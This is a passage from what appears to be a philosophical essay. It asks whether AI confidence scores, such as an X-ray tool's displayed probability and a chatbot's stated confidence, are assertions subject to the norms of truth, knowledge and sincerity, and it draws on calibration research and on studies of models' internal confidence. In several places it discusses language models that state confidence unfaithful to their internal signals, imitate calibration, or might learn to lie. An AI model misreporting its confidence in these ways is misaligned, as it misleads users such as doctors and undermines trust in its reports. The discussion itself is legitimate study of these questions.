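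Smartt (2019), in *From outside of ethics*, explains that credences seem unfit to be knowledge because knowledge has to be true, and people don't ordinarily call a credence true. Moss answers that the content of the credence is "it is 87% likely that she has pneumonia", which people do call true or false. She also argues that credences can fall short of knowledge in the ways that beliefs do. In one of her examples, Alice receives an injection of adrenaline in an experiment without being told what it is. She then meets her friend Bert, notices her fluttering nerves, and becomes fairly confident that she finds him attractive. She probably does, and her confidence is reasonable, but it came from the injection. Moss concludes that Alice's credence is justified but isn't knowledge, because she got it right by luck.

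A score can also be right by luck. Suppose the hospital connects the tool to a second site, where nobody has tested it, and 40% of the patients X-rayed there also happen to have pneumonia. The tool's 87% will then be right at the new site, just as the stopped clock was right at 4.35. The truth norm lets the maker assert the score there, but the knowledge norm doesn't. If only 25% of the new patients had pneumonia, a patient scored at 87% would have a 77% chance of it, and the maker would have had no warning.

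Knowledge might also require that the tool be reliable for this kind of patient, which calibration doesn't guarantee even at the original hospital. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients marked 87% have scars from an old lung infection, and the network often misclassifies such scars as pneumonia. Of these 100 patients, 51 have pneumonia, as do 819 of the other 900. The total is still 870, so the tool is calibrated, and its maker can know that 87% of the patients marked this way have pneumonia. But the maker doesn't know that a scarred patient is 87% likely to have it, and a doctor who can see the scars should put the figure at about 51%.

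Moss sets a requirement of this kind in a legal example, which MacFarlane (2019) retells in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*. The organisers of a rodeo know that 60% of the people there climbed the fence to avoid paying. A civil case requires proof only that a claim is more likely than not, but the organisers still can't sue an arbitrary spectator, Elwood. According to Moss, they have a justified credence of 0.6 that he climbed the fence, but they don't *know* that he is 60% likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistic.

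If every statistical judgement had to meet that standard, no score could be knowledge. But Easwaran reports that, on Moss's view, someone can know that a bird is yellow because 90% of the birds with that call are yellow. Elwood's case differs because legal and moral norms require people to consider whether a particular person is an exception. The patient seems to fall between Elwood and the bird. Nobody is accusing her of anything, and the score depends on her own X-ray, whereas the rodeo statistic has nothing to do with Elwood in particular. But her doctor has a duty to consider whether she is an exception, for instance because of her scars.

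### MacFarlane's doubts

MacFarlane is sympathetic to Moss's project but thinks that two features of knowledge cause trouble for it. One is that knowledge has to be true. His example is a tossed coin that nobody has looked at yet, but a patient waiting for a CT scan raises the same problem. Suppose a doctor knows this morning that pneumonia is 87% likely, and that the scan this afternoon will settle whether the patient has it. She expects to know by evening either that the patient certainly has pneumonia or that the patient certainly doesn't. Either way, she will then know that pneumonia isn't 87% likely. But if what she knows now is true, she can't come to know its opposite, so she would have to expect the scan to lead her into error, which is absurd.

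MacFarlane's solution makes the truth of such claims relative to the situation from which someone assesses them. The 87% is then true as assessed this morning and false as assessed this evening. Moss rejects this kind of relativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rules of assertion that go with MacFarlane's view are that a speaker must assert only what is true as assessed from her own situation at the time, and must retract it if it later turns out not to be true. These rules suit a displayed score fairly well. The maker could properly show 87% this morning, and the hospital would have a reason to take it off the screen once the scan was back.

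MacFarlane's other doubt concerns luck. Many philosophers hold that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that the person couldn't easily have been wrong. The usual test is that the belief wouldn't be false in any situation that might easily have come about. But the patient might easily have stayed well, and then it wouldn't be 87% likely that she had pneumonia, so the doctor's credence would fail the test. Moss replies that the answer depends on how one describes the situation. If one thinks of it as the one in which the patient stayed well, 87% is false there, but if one thinks of it as the one in which she came to the hospital an hour later, 87% can still be true.

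MacFarlane thinks this concedes too much. A man who says that his lottery ticket probably lost doesn't stop knowing this when someone makes him vividly imagine that it won. MacFarlane would rather give up the test for probabilities and exclude luck another way. For a score, a fairly obvious way is to ask whether the tool would still have been calibrated if the hospital, its scanners or its patients had been slightly different.

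The maker needs Moss's theory only if the display expresses somebody's credence of 0.87. MacFarlane points out that hardly anyone would deny that people can know it's likely to snow. Moss's claim is controversial because she holds that believing this is simply having a high credence in snow, not having a belief about frequencies or evidence. A maker that has followed 1,000 patients can know a frequency in the ordinary way. If the display states that frequency, the maker can satisfy the knowledge norm without any credence being knowledge.

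### Fitting a norm and being subject to it

All of this assumed that the maker asserts something, and a good result on these tests doesn't show that it does. A good thermometer that reads 39 °C when the patient's temperature is 39 °C gives a true figure, reliably and not by luck, but it asserts nothing, so fitting these norms isn't sufficient for making an assertion. It isn't necessary either, since a liar asserts things without fitting any of them.

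On Williamson's view, an assertion must be subject to the knowledge norm but need not satisfy it. He calls the norm *constitutive* of assertion, by analogy with the rules of a game. He means that it necessarily applies to every assertion, so an act under a different rule would be a different kind of act. Marsili (2019) points out in *The norm of assertion* that philosophers already used the word in another sense, which comes from John Searle. In Searle's sense, a constitutive rule is a definition, such as the rule that attacking the king so that no move can save it counts as checkmate. Nobody can break this rule, because a player who doesn't meet its conditions hasn't given checkmate. Williamson's norm is more like an order, which people can disobey. If it were a definition in Searle's sense, nobody could assert anything without knowing it.

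Marsili separates two rules that he thinks philosophers have run together, where C is the required property:

- One must: assert *p* only if *p* has C.
- One asserts *p* if and only if, in saying *p*, one is subject to the obligation that *p* must have C.

A liar breaks the rule that begins "One must" but still makes an assertion according to the definition below it. By that definition, if the X-ray display is an assertion, it is one because whoever shows it is under an obligation. A calibration test can show whether the maker has met such an obligation, but not whether the maker had one.

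The obligation also has to come from the norm of assertion. Thermometer makers have a duty to make their thermometers accurate, but nobody concludes that they assert every reading. In the standard version of the theory, the norm applies to an assertion *because* it is an assertion, while rules of law, morality or politeness apply to it as they would to other actions. The maker's duty not to print 95% could simply be a duty not to sell a misleading product. A doctor who complained that the number should have been 87% would be right whichever kind of duty the maker had, so the complaint doesn't show that anyone made an assertion.

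According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?*, some philosophers think the norm of assertion, even in ordinary speech, is only one instance of a more general norm on the reasoning behind people's actions. If they are right, using the 95% to decide on antibiotics could fall under the same general norm as asserting it.

It is also unclear why a norm of assertion applies. The rules of chess apply because people decide to play chess, and someone who moves two pieces of wood without deciding to play hasn't castled. Nobody seems to make a comparable decision about assertion. People seem to recognise an utterance as an assertion before they evaluate it. If so, they can't be using the norm to work out what is an assertion.

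The norm of assertion may be in force because speakers collectively accept it. Their acceptance would have to be tacit, since philosophers disagree about what the norm is and consult their intuitions to find out, whereas chess players know the rule for how a bishop moves. Or assertion may be governed by a certain norm by nature, whatever anyone thinks, but then it is hard to see how the norm influences what people say. Each speaker might instead have a private norm, but then people with different norms should regularly misinterpret one another, and they don't seem to. Or sanctions against those who break the norm may put it in force. If the norm depends on acceptance or sanctions, the evidence about whether it applies to an AI's confidence score has to come from how people treat the AI's maker when the score is wrong, and in particular whether they accuse the maker of a false claim or only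 of selling a faulty tool.

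## Sincerity, and whether the system has a confidence to report

A doctor who says "Pneumonia is 87% likely" while thinking the chances are even does something wrong, even if 87% is the right figure. She breaks the sincerity norm, which requires speakers to assert only what they believe, but not the truth norm, because what she says is true. For probabilities, the sincerity norm means reporting 87% only if one's credence is 0.87. If she says "I'm 87% sure" instead, she breaks both norms, because that sentence is about her own credence and is false.

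The chatbot's "I am 87% confident that this is pneumonia" is also about the speaker's own credence. If the chatbot has no credence, the sentence is literally false and can't be sincere. The X-ray tool's display doesn't mention anyone's confidence, but it too can be sincere only if it expresses somebody's credence. People at the company might have that credence, but the system that produced the number is a more obvious candidate.

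### Honest forecasts

Weather forecasters have long had to think about this because they issue probabilities every day. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It has *consistency* if it matches the forecaster's own judgment, *quality* if it matches the weather that follows, and *value* if it helps people make better decisions. The sincerity norm for probabilities requires consistency in this sense.

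If the X-ray tool prints 95% and doctors therefore treat more of the patients who need it, the altered number has more value than 87%. But it has lower quality, because only 87% of the patients have pneumonia, and it lacks consistency if it comes from someone whose own judgment is 87%. A maker that defends the 95% by pointing to better treatment is defending its value, not its quality or consistency.

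Consistency is hard to check from outside because the forecaster's judgment usually isn't on record, although the forecasts and the weather are. Brooks and Doswell (1996) compared forecasts with observations and wrote that they couldn't say anything about consistency.

A good scoring system can at least remove the motive for insincerity. The Brier score penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a doctor's credence in pneumonia is $c$ and she reports $r$. She expects a penalty of $(1-r)^2$ with probability $c$ and of $r^2$ with probability $1-c$, which gives

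$$c(1-r)^2+(1-c)r^2=c(1-c)+(r-c)^2$$

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who has credence $c$ and reports $r$ expects a penalty of $c(1-c) + (r-c)^2$. Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports her real credence. With a credence of 0.87, she expects a penalty of 0.1131 if she reports 0.87 and 0.1195 if she reports 0.95. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their real forecast. They write that proper rules encourage forecasters to be honest.

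Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance from the outcome, without the square, the same doctor's expected penalty would be 0.226 for reporting 87%, 0.167 for reporting 95% and 0.13 for reporting 100%, so she would do best by claiming to be certain.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to score best by reporting their actual confidence, but they may not in fact score best. A doctor might be 95% sure that each of a group of patients is ill when only 87% of them are. She is sincere if she reports 95%, and she expects that report to minimise her penalty, but her average penalty would be lower if she reported 87%. Developers can also train a model on the Brier score, which pushes its percentages towards the observed frequencies whether or not the model has any credence for them to match.

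### Calibration without sincerity

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. But her 30% is insincere on a morning when she can see a storm coming and is nearly certain of rain. The doctor who really is 95% sure is sincere but badly calibrated.

A language model could be calibrated in a similarly empty way. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), early work on stated confidence included fine-tuning GPT-3 to write probabilities such as "61%". Keeling and Street quote a 2022 warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual". Lin and colleagues thought such a model could still be dishonest in a way. Also in 2022, Kadavath and colleagues wrote that honest systems would have to evaluate their own confidence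 faithfully as well as accurately.

More recent work measures the two properties separately. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" for the match between the confidence a model expresses and the confidence it has, and contrasts it with ordinary calibration, the match between expressed confidence and the facts. Faithful calibration is close to Murphy's consistency, but it makes sense only if the model has a confidence of its own.

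### Whether a model has credences

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally mean it literally, that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that current ways of measuring credences may not work even if models have them.

Researchers attribute confidence to models about films and many other things, not only about which word comes next, so "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is hard to read as shorthand for a next-word probability. It is also hard to read as shorthand for a useful number that an engineer can get out of the model, because researchers worry about models that merely imitate a calibrated person, and in doing so they assume that having confidence differs from imitating it.

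Keeling and Street use "credences" to mean real mental states of the kind people have. Economists often use the word in a weaker sense, in which an agent has credences if its choices fit a certain mathematical pattern. Keeling and Street give little weight to models' reports about their own credences, because training leads models to reproduce the way people talk. A better argument that models have credences is that this might explain some of their abilities. Some models can find their way around a simulated space using text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because they have degrees of confidence about where things are. But learned patterns in language might also explain this.

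There is also some evidence from inside the models. Researchers can train a small separate network, a *probe*, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the statement it is processing is true. Such probes do better than chance, so the activity contains information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that this doesn't make the activity a belief, since probes could make the same predictions if the model had *desires* whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. The probes' success also doesn't show that the model assigns a degree of confidence to each statement, which a credence requires.

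Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a different reason for doubt, which applies only to models trained solely to predict text. A belief is defective if it's false, but nothing is wrong with imagining that one is a head chef when one isn't. Such a model's internal states do their job if they help predict text, whether or not they represent the world correctly. On this argument, the model has no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed picture of the world. Fine-tuning can change this. If people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness, training favours internal states that help it give true answers, and truth becomes part of what those states are for. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this step may have a gap, because raters reward what they *think* is true.

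The X-ray classifier does surprisingly well on this test. Its training rewards it for matching diagnoses, so the function of its internal states is to represent the patient's condition correctly, or at least to agree with whoever made the diagnoses. But a credence in Keeling and Street's sense also helps explain the behavior of whoever or whatever holds it. The classifier only outputs its 0.87, and the doctor decides whether to give antibiotics. It seems more natural to say that the classifier carries information about the patient, as tracks in the snow carry information about passing animals, than that it is fairly sure she has pneumonia.

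### Reading a credence off token probabilities

If a language model does have credences, the probabilities it gives to possible next words, or *tokens*, might reveal them. Suppose someone shows a chatbot the X-ray and asks, "Does this patient have pneumonia?" Suppose also that the chatbot gives a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to equivalents such as "Sure", 0.09 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.20 to "Probably", and 0.11 to replies that don't answer the question. The result then depends heavily on the rule:

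| Rule | Calculation | Credence in pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Count only "Yes" | 0.50 | 50% |
| Count every way of saying yes | 0.50 + 0.10 | 60% |
| Divide the yes answers by all yes and no answers | 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.09) | 87% |

Keeling and Street reject all three rules. Counting only "Yes" arbitrarily ignores its synonyms. Counting every way of saying yes treats irrelevant replies as doubts about pneumonia. Dividing the probability of a yes answer by the total probability of yes and no answers avoids both mistakes, but it discards the 20% chance of "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the diagnosis. There is no obvious way to combine that 20% with the 60% chance of saying yes.

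Hofweber and colleagues defend the rule that gives 87%. With $as(p)$ for the total probability of assenting to $p$ and $ds(p)$ for that of dissenting, they define the model's credence as

$$cr(p)=\frac{as(p)}{as(p)+ds(p)}$$

They leave out hedged answers on purpose. If "Probably" helped determine the model's credence, one couldn't then ask whether "Probably" was the right word for a model with that credence. This seems a good reason if the aim is to test sincerity, though it doesn't show that the balance of yes and no measures belief.

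The answer also depends on things that have nothing to do with the patient. Keeling and Street note that "Is it true that she has pneumonia?" can give different probabilities from "Does she have pneumonia?" So can a setting called *temperature*, which users adjust to make a model's text more or less predictable. With $x_k$ for the raw value that the model computes for token $k$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

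$$p_k=\frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

If a model that must answer "Yes" or "No" gives "Yes" a probability of 87% at a temperature of 1, it gives "Yes" 98% at 0.5 and 72% at 2. A user surely can't change what a model believes by changing the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the natural one to measure at. Temperature also affects the results of asking repeatedly and counting the answers, and they find no explanation of why the spread of answers should reflect a credence even at the right temperature. They think a single stated percentage is even less reliable, because the model picks it at random from several it might have written.

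Hofweber and colleagues say that their definition won't work for a model that has learned to lie, because it assumes that the model's answers reveal what the model believes. The definition could expose a chatbot that writes "95%" when its yes and no probabilities give 87%. But if the chatbot's yes and no answers were also insincere, the definition would assign it the wrong credence.

### Whether stated confidence follows internal signals

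If stated confidence is sincere, it should at least vary with something inside the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested this on 30 publicly available models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. In eight sets of questions with fixed answer options, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.48 when they averaged each model's figures over a whole task, but that is little help to a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

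The correlation was weak partly because many models gave nearly every answer a high rating. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were also worse calibrated, with an average error of 0.29 against 0.19 for models without that training. Approval or criticism in the prompt tended to raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the internal probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues stress that these internal probabilities aren't a model's true uncertainty either. The low correlation therefore shows that the ratings and the probabilities can't both be good measures of a credence, but it doesn't show which is a poor measure.

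Other researchers compare a model's *wording* with how consistently it answers. If a model states flatly that a patient has pneumonia, but only 60% of its repeated answers agree, its decisiveness is 1 and its confidence is 0.6. The answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between them, or 0.6. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) bases the decisiveness of hedges such as "possibly" on research into how people understand them. The usual overall score gives equal weight to each level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets only about 0.5. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true. They also found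 only a weak relation between how assertive its explanations sounded and its internal certainty.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that stated confidence comes from something inside the model, although the results above might suggest that it is just a learned way of talking. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a question and its own answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence, and changed the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer. Pushing the activity towards a pattern typical of high confidence raised the rating, and pushing it the other way lowered the rating. A language model processes text in order, so its activity at the line break can't depend on the later request.

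Kumaran and colleagues also copied the activity at the line break from one question to another. Copying it from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating lowered the high rating, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying between two highly rated questions had no comparable effect. So the model seems to form an assessment as it answers and retrieve it when someone asks for a rating. This assessment contains more than the probabilities of the words in the answer, which explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, whereas the activity at the line break explained 38%. They found much the same mechanism in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small.

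An internal assessment is a better candidate for a credence if it also affects what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with the option of declining to answer. It declined 57% of them. The probability the model had assigned to its first answer, after recalibration, predicted which questions it would decline much better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to decline as to answer.

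They then pushed Gemma 3 27B's activity towards low confidence, and it declined 66.5% of the questions. When they pushed it towards high confidence, it declined only 7%. They had found the direction to push in by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer over declining with questions on which that preference was weaker, so it isn't very surprising that pushing in this direction changed how often the model declined.

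In the same study, stated confidence also helped to predict when a model would decline, in all four models tested and even after allowing for the probability of the answer. But stated confidence was a worse guide than that probability to whether the answer was right, and the two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes related work from this year by Miao and Ungar, who found that the signal tracking whether an answer is right lies at right angles to the one tracking stated confidence inside the models they studied, so one can change without the other.

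The sincerity norm is hard to apply even if models have credences, because a model may have more than one internal signal of confidence. Suppose one signal corresponds to 87% and another to 95%, and each affects whether the model answers. If the model writes "95%", it reports one signal correctly and the other wrongly. A doctor can be in a similar position when she feels sure of a diagnosis but keeps ordering tests, and people don't usually call her insincere for saying she is sure. A percentage based on neither signal, for instance because the user had praised the model, would look more like insincerity.

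Credences should also respond to evidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave models passages to read before answering. GPT-4o's average stated confidence on science questions rose from 92.5% to 98.6% when the passage supported the right answer. It fell to 86.1% when the passage was irrelevant, although an irrelevant passage shouldn't change a credence. When the older GPT-3.5 answered mathematics problems, misleading passages raised its stated confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. That looks worse than it is, because the passages may have persuaded the model to give a different answer, and a person misled in the same way would be confident too.

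A mismatch between a model's words and its internal signals needn't be insincere. A learner of English who says "possibly" when she means "probably" misreports her credence without intending to. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) found in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* that models have a limited and unreliable ability to choose such expressions, so some of the mismatch may come from a lack of skill.

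The X-ray classifier can't have a gap like this, because its software turns the network's output into a displayed score by fixed steps, and no part of it assesses the patient and then decides what to report. If the screen shows 95% where the calibrated estimate is 87%, someone at the company made it do so. The chatbot at least has internal signals that its words could misreport, so it is a better candidate than the classifier for being sincere or insincere in its own right.

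### Whether a model can mean anything

Even if a chatbot has a credence of 0.87, it may be unable to assert anything. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends her audience to believe it, partly because they recognise that intention. If a chatbot has no such intentions, it means nothing in Grice's sense by "I am 87% confident", just as a parrot means nothing by "Good morning".

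Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have even a literal meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so her intention determined what she said, despite her listeners' reasonable interpretation.

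They extend the argument from ambiguous words to language in general. "Malik is quite tall" may be true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Her intention also settles which variety of English she is speaking, and so whether "boot" means footwear or part of a car. Without such intentions, they argue, there is no fact about what a sentence says. This argument seems to apply to the chatbot's percentage. "There is an 87% chance of pneumonia" could mean the chance given the evidence in the X-ray, the chance given everything in the patient's notes, or the frequency among similar patients. If only an intention could settle which of these is meant, and the chatbot has no intentions, its sentence has no definite content for it to assert.

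One reply is that a speaker can borrow a meaning from other people. Someone who has never had contact with Aristotle can still refer to him, because she uses the name as others do. Several philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, have suggested that language models refer to things this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that borrowing happens but think it is rare. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, she can truly report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", and "bat" then means whatever that speaker meant. But it would be odd for her to say flatly that a bat is stuck there if she doesn't know which kind it is.

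This answer is less convincing when a user has already fixed the meaning. If a doctor asks, "Given this X-ray alone, how likely is it that she has pneumonia?", and the chatbot replies "87%", the doctor's question settles what the percentage is about. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the word "tall", they set aside cases in which a model relies on an earlier prompt from the user. They could still say that "87%" has a meaning only for the doctor, not for the chatbot, but that is weaker than claiming that the output is meaningless.

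They also give two reasons for thinking that models lack the intentions. The first is that models learn only from text, and so have no information about the things words refer to. This doesn't apply straightforwardly to a chatbot that can read X-rays, since its training includes images. The second is that models process information in the wrong way to have such attitudes. Whether that is right depends on what an intention is. Someone who thinks that a state counts as a credence because of what it does, whatever it is made of, could say the same about intentions. She would then need evidence that some state in the chatbot functions as an intention, and an internal assessment of an answer isn't enough evidence.

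If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a chatbot can't be insincere, because it doesn't say anything. People could still learn from its percentages, as both philosophers accept. The objection is weaker against the X-ray tool's display than against the chatbot's sentence, although the sentence looks more like an assertion. People at the company chose the word "Pneumonia" and the percentage beside it, and presumably intended doctors to understand both in a certain way.

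### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers write rules on the assumption that a model can be honest about its uncertainty. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The new version treats honesty and transparency together as one of five main values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

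Calibration alone wouldn't satisfy this rule. A model that is right 87% of the time could write "87%" beside every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't be truthful about which answers it was unsure of. To check whether a model follows the rule, OpenAI would have to decide what counts as the model's uncertainty. The probability of an answer, the agreement among repeated answers and the signal behind stated confidence can all give different figures. The rule is also about how models behave, so if a hospital's software changed a chatbot's "87%" to "95%" before a doctor saw it, the chatbot would have followed the rule even though the doctor got the wrong number.

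## Commitment, challenge and sanction

A doctor can hold a colleague to a diagnosis without knowing what the colleague believed. If the colleague says "It's pneumonia," the doctor can ask for reasons, and can complain if the patient turns out to have heart failure. Commitment theories define assertion by consequences like these, so they can leave open whether a model has a credence. But on these theories someone has to answer for the claim, and it isn't obvious who that is when a model produces the percentage.

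### From Peirce to Brandom

Peirce compared assertion to signing a contract or taking an oath. In a passage that Marsili quotes in *The definition of assertion* (2024), Peirce wrote that a speaker whose assertion isn't true is "liable to the penalties of the social law", unless the speaker has "a definite and sufficient excuse". Most of these penalties are informal. People blame speakers who tell them something false and trust those speakers less next time.

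Brandom was more interested in a speaker's obligations before anyone knows whether she is right. He describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each participant keeps score of what the others are committed to and entitled to claim. Labinaz sets out the rules in *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family* (2018). Someone who asserts that the red pen is on the kitchen table also commits herself to what follows from this, for example that the kitchen has a table. Other people treat her as entitled to the claim until someone challenges it, and they may repeat it on her authority. If challenged, she must give reasons, refer the challenger to someone else, or take the claim back.

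Doctors already treat displayed scores a little like this. One doctor copies "Pneumonia: 87%" into a patient's notes, and when another questions it, she replies, "That's what the tool gave." In Brandom's game, this reply refers the challenger to someone else, and it works only if someone further along can take up the challenge.

Hedges are a problem for this game, however. Labinaz points out that if someone says the pen is *probably* on the table, the right challenge is "What makes you think so?" rather than "How do you know?", because she hasn't claimed to know. Her hearers also can't go on to state flatly that the pen is there. She seems to be partly committed, but Labinaz argues that Brandom's model allows only full commitment or none. If the percentage on the X-ray display is a hedge, Brandom's model can't explain how 95% commits the maker more strongly than 87%. If the percentage is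 part of the content, this problem doesn't arise, because the maker is fully committed to one probability or the other, and nobody can be entitled to both.

### Marsili's definition

Marsili thinks earlier writers conflated two kinds of responsibility. Speakers are *accountable* for a proposition if others may criticise them when it turns out to be false. They have *discursive responsibility* for it if others may expect them to show that it is true in response to a legitimate challenge.

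A speaker's duty to defend a claim and her exposure to blame if it is false can each occur without the other. Suppose a man at a work dinner says he bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together, although he knows they are absent because he didn't invite one and asked the other to stay late at the office. He presented the suggestion as a guess, so he can decline to defend it, but his colleagues may still criticise him when they find out what he knew. In a debating competition, by contrast, a speaker has to defend the position she is assigned, but nobody blames her if it is false.

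Even both responsibilities together don't amount to assertion. The philosopher Peter Pagin imagines someone who says, "I hereby commit myself to the following proposition: Socrates never existed." She accepts criticism if Socrates did exist, and she agrees to defend the proposition, but she doesn't seem to have *claimed* that he never existed. She could add, without contradicting herself, that he did. Marsili therefore requires a speaker to present the proposition as true, which means performing an act that is incorrect if the proposition is false. In full, his definition is that a speaker asserts *p* if and only if she:

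- utters an expression with the content *p*,
- thereby presents *p* as true, and
- thereby becomes committed to *p*, which means becoming both accountable and discursively responsible for it.

An "expression" can be a fragment, so "Pneumonia: 87%" can count as one even though it has no verb. The expression must have *p* as its content, which excludes anything a speaker only implies.

Marsili uses challenges to tell assertions from guesses. "What makes you think that?" is a fair response to both "Luca kissed Mara last night" and "I guess that Luca kissed Mara last night," but "Is that true?" is a fair response only to the first. Someone who was guessing can reply that she doesn't know, but someone who stated it as a fact can't dismiss the question so easily.

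A challenge can also sound odd for reasons unrelated to guessing. If someone says "Eat the damn cake!", it makes no sense to ask whether that is true, because the speaker has made no claim. Marsili calls such a challenge *illegitimate*. If someone says "I am uttering a sentence", the same question is *redundant*, since everyone can already tell that it is true. An utterance is not an assertion if challenges to its truth are illegitimate, but it may well be one if they are redundant. Good manners can also keep people from making a challenge. Mourners don't interrupt a eulogy to ask whether the speaker really loved the dead woman, but he has still asserted that he did.

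### Challenging the two displays

Suppose a doctor looks at "Pneumonia: 87%" and asks, "Is that true?" If the display is a guarded diagnosis, she is asking whether the patient has pneumonia. The maker can reply that it doesn't know, which is why the tool shows 87% instead of a plain diagnosis. By Marsili's test, the maker hasn't asserted that the patient has pneumonia, because it can dismiss the question as a guesser would.

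If the display gives a probability or a frequency, the doctor is asking whether 87% of patients with this score really have pneumonia. The challenge seems legitimate, because a hospital that had bought the tool to help with diagnosis would be astonished to hear that the maker had only been guessing. The maker could meet the challenge with a study comparing its scores with later diagnoses. If the study gave 87% but the maker displayed 95%, it would have no honest answer. The maker would also be accountable for the figure, since doctors could fairly criticise it once enough diagnoses had shown the figure to be wrong.

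Doctors won't ask this about every X-ray. If the hospital has already checked the scores against its own patients, they don't need to ask, and their not asking doesn't show that nobody is committed.

The test is still less decisive than it looks, because the maker might have to defend its product without having claimed that this particular figure is right. Someone who says that Luca kissed Mara has to produce evidence about the two of them, and being usually right about such things isn't enough. But the evidence for a particular 87% is mostly the tool's performance on other patients. The maker would cite the same study to defend either a claim or a device, so the study can't show which of the two it was defending.

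The classifier itself can't answer a challenge. The hospital could refer the doctor to the company, but a company needs more than a help desk to make a proxy assertion, that is, to assert something through its product. Jülich (2026) argues in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* that if a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption, the chatbot is entitled to give a flat yes or no only with a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. Although a percentage isn't a flat verdict, a published calibration record for each hospital would similarly give doctors something definite to challenge.

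When the chatbot says "I am 87% confident that this is pneumonia", the doctor can at least question it directly. If she asks whether the patient really has pneumonia, the chatbot can reply that it isn't certain, as a human colleague could. If she asks whether it is really 87% confident, she is asking something that would be strange to ask a colleague, because people usually take a colleague's word for how sure she feels. The question isn't redundant for a chatbot, because many models' stated confidence only loosely follows their internal signals.

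The chatbot will probably reply, perhaps by describing a shadow in the lower left lung, but that doesn't show it had a duty to reply. If it had one, the doctor could properly hold the lack of a good answer against it, and it is hard to see what that would involve.

### "AI can make mistakes"

Companies often display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" near a chatbot's answers. The notice might seem to cancel anyone's commitment to those answers.

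Marsili discusses a similar suggestion about anonymous internet posts. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg noted that people expect less reliability from anonymous speakers, and Pagin concluded that such speakers have hardly any commitment to what they say. Marsili replies that being open to sanction in principle is different from being open to it in practice. Nobody can punish a prank caller who tells a lie from an isolated phone box, but if people found out who he was, they would be entitled to blame him, so he is still committed to what he said. His listeners trust him less because they realise he can lie without being punished.

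The notice "AI can make mistakes" probably also lowers trust without removing any commitment. A doctor who says "I do make mistakes, but this is pneumonia" has still asserted that it is pneumonia, because a general admission of fallibility doesn't turn a particular claim into a guess. Saying "This is only a guess" does, because it is about the claim itself. A notice could do the same. If the maker of the X-ray tool wrote beside each score that it wasn't a probability and that doctors shouldn't read it as one, the maker would be withdrawing the content to which it might otherwise be committed.

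A general notice may be more useful as an excuse, which Marsili distinguishes from having no commitment. As with the hospital's new scanner, the notice could help to excuse an error the maker couldn't have foreseen, but not a 95% the maker printed deliberately. Besides, a doctor would naturally take "mistakes" to mean the few healthy patients that a calibrated 95% already allows for, not the extra ones hidden by the altered number.

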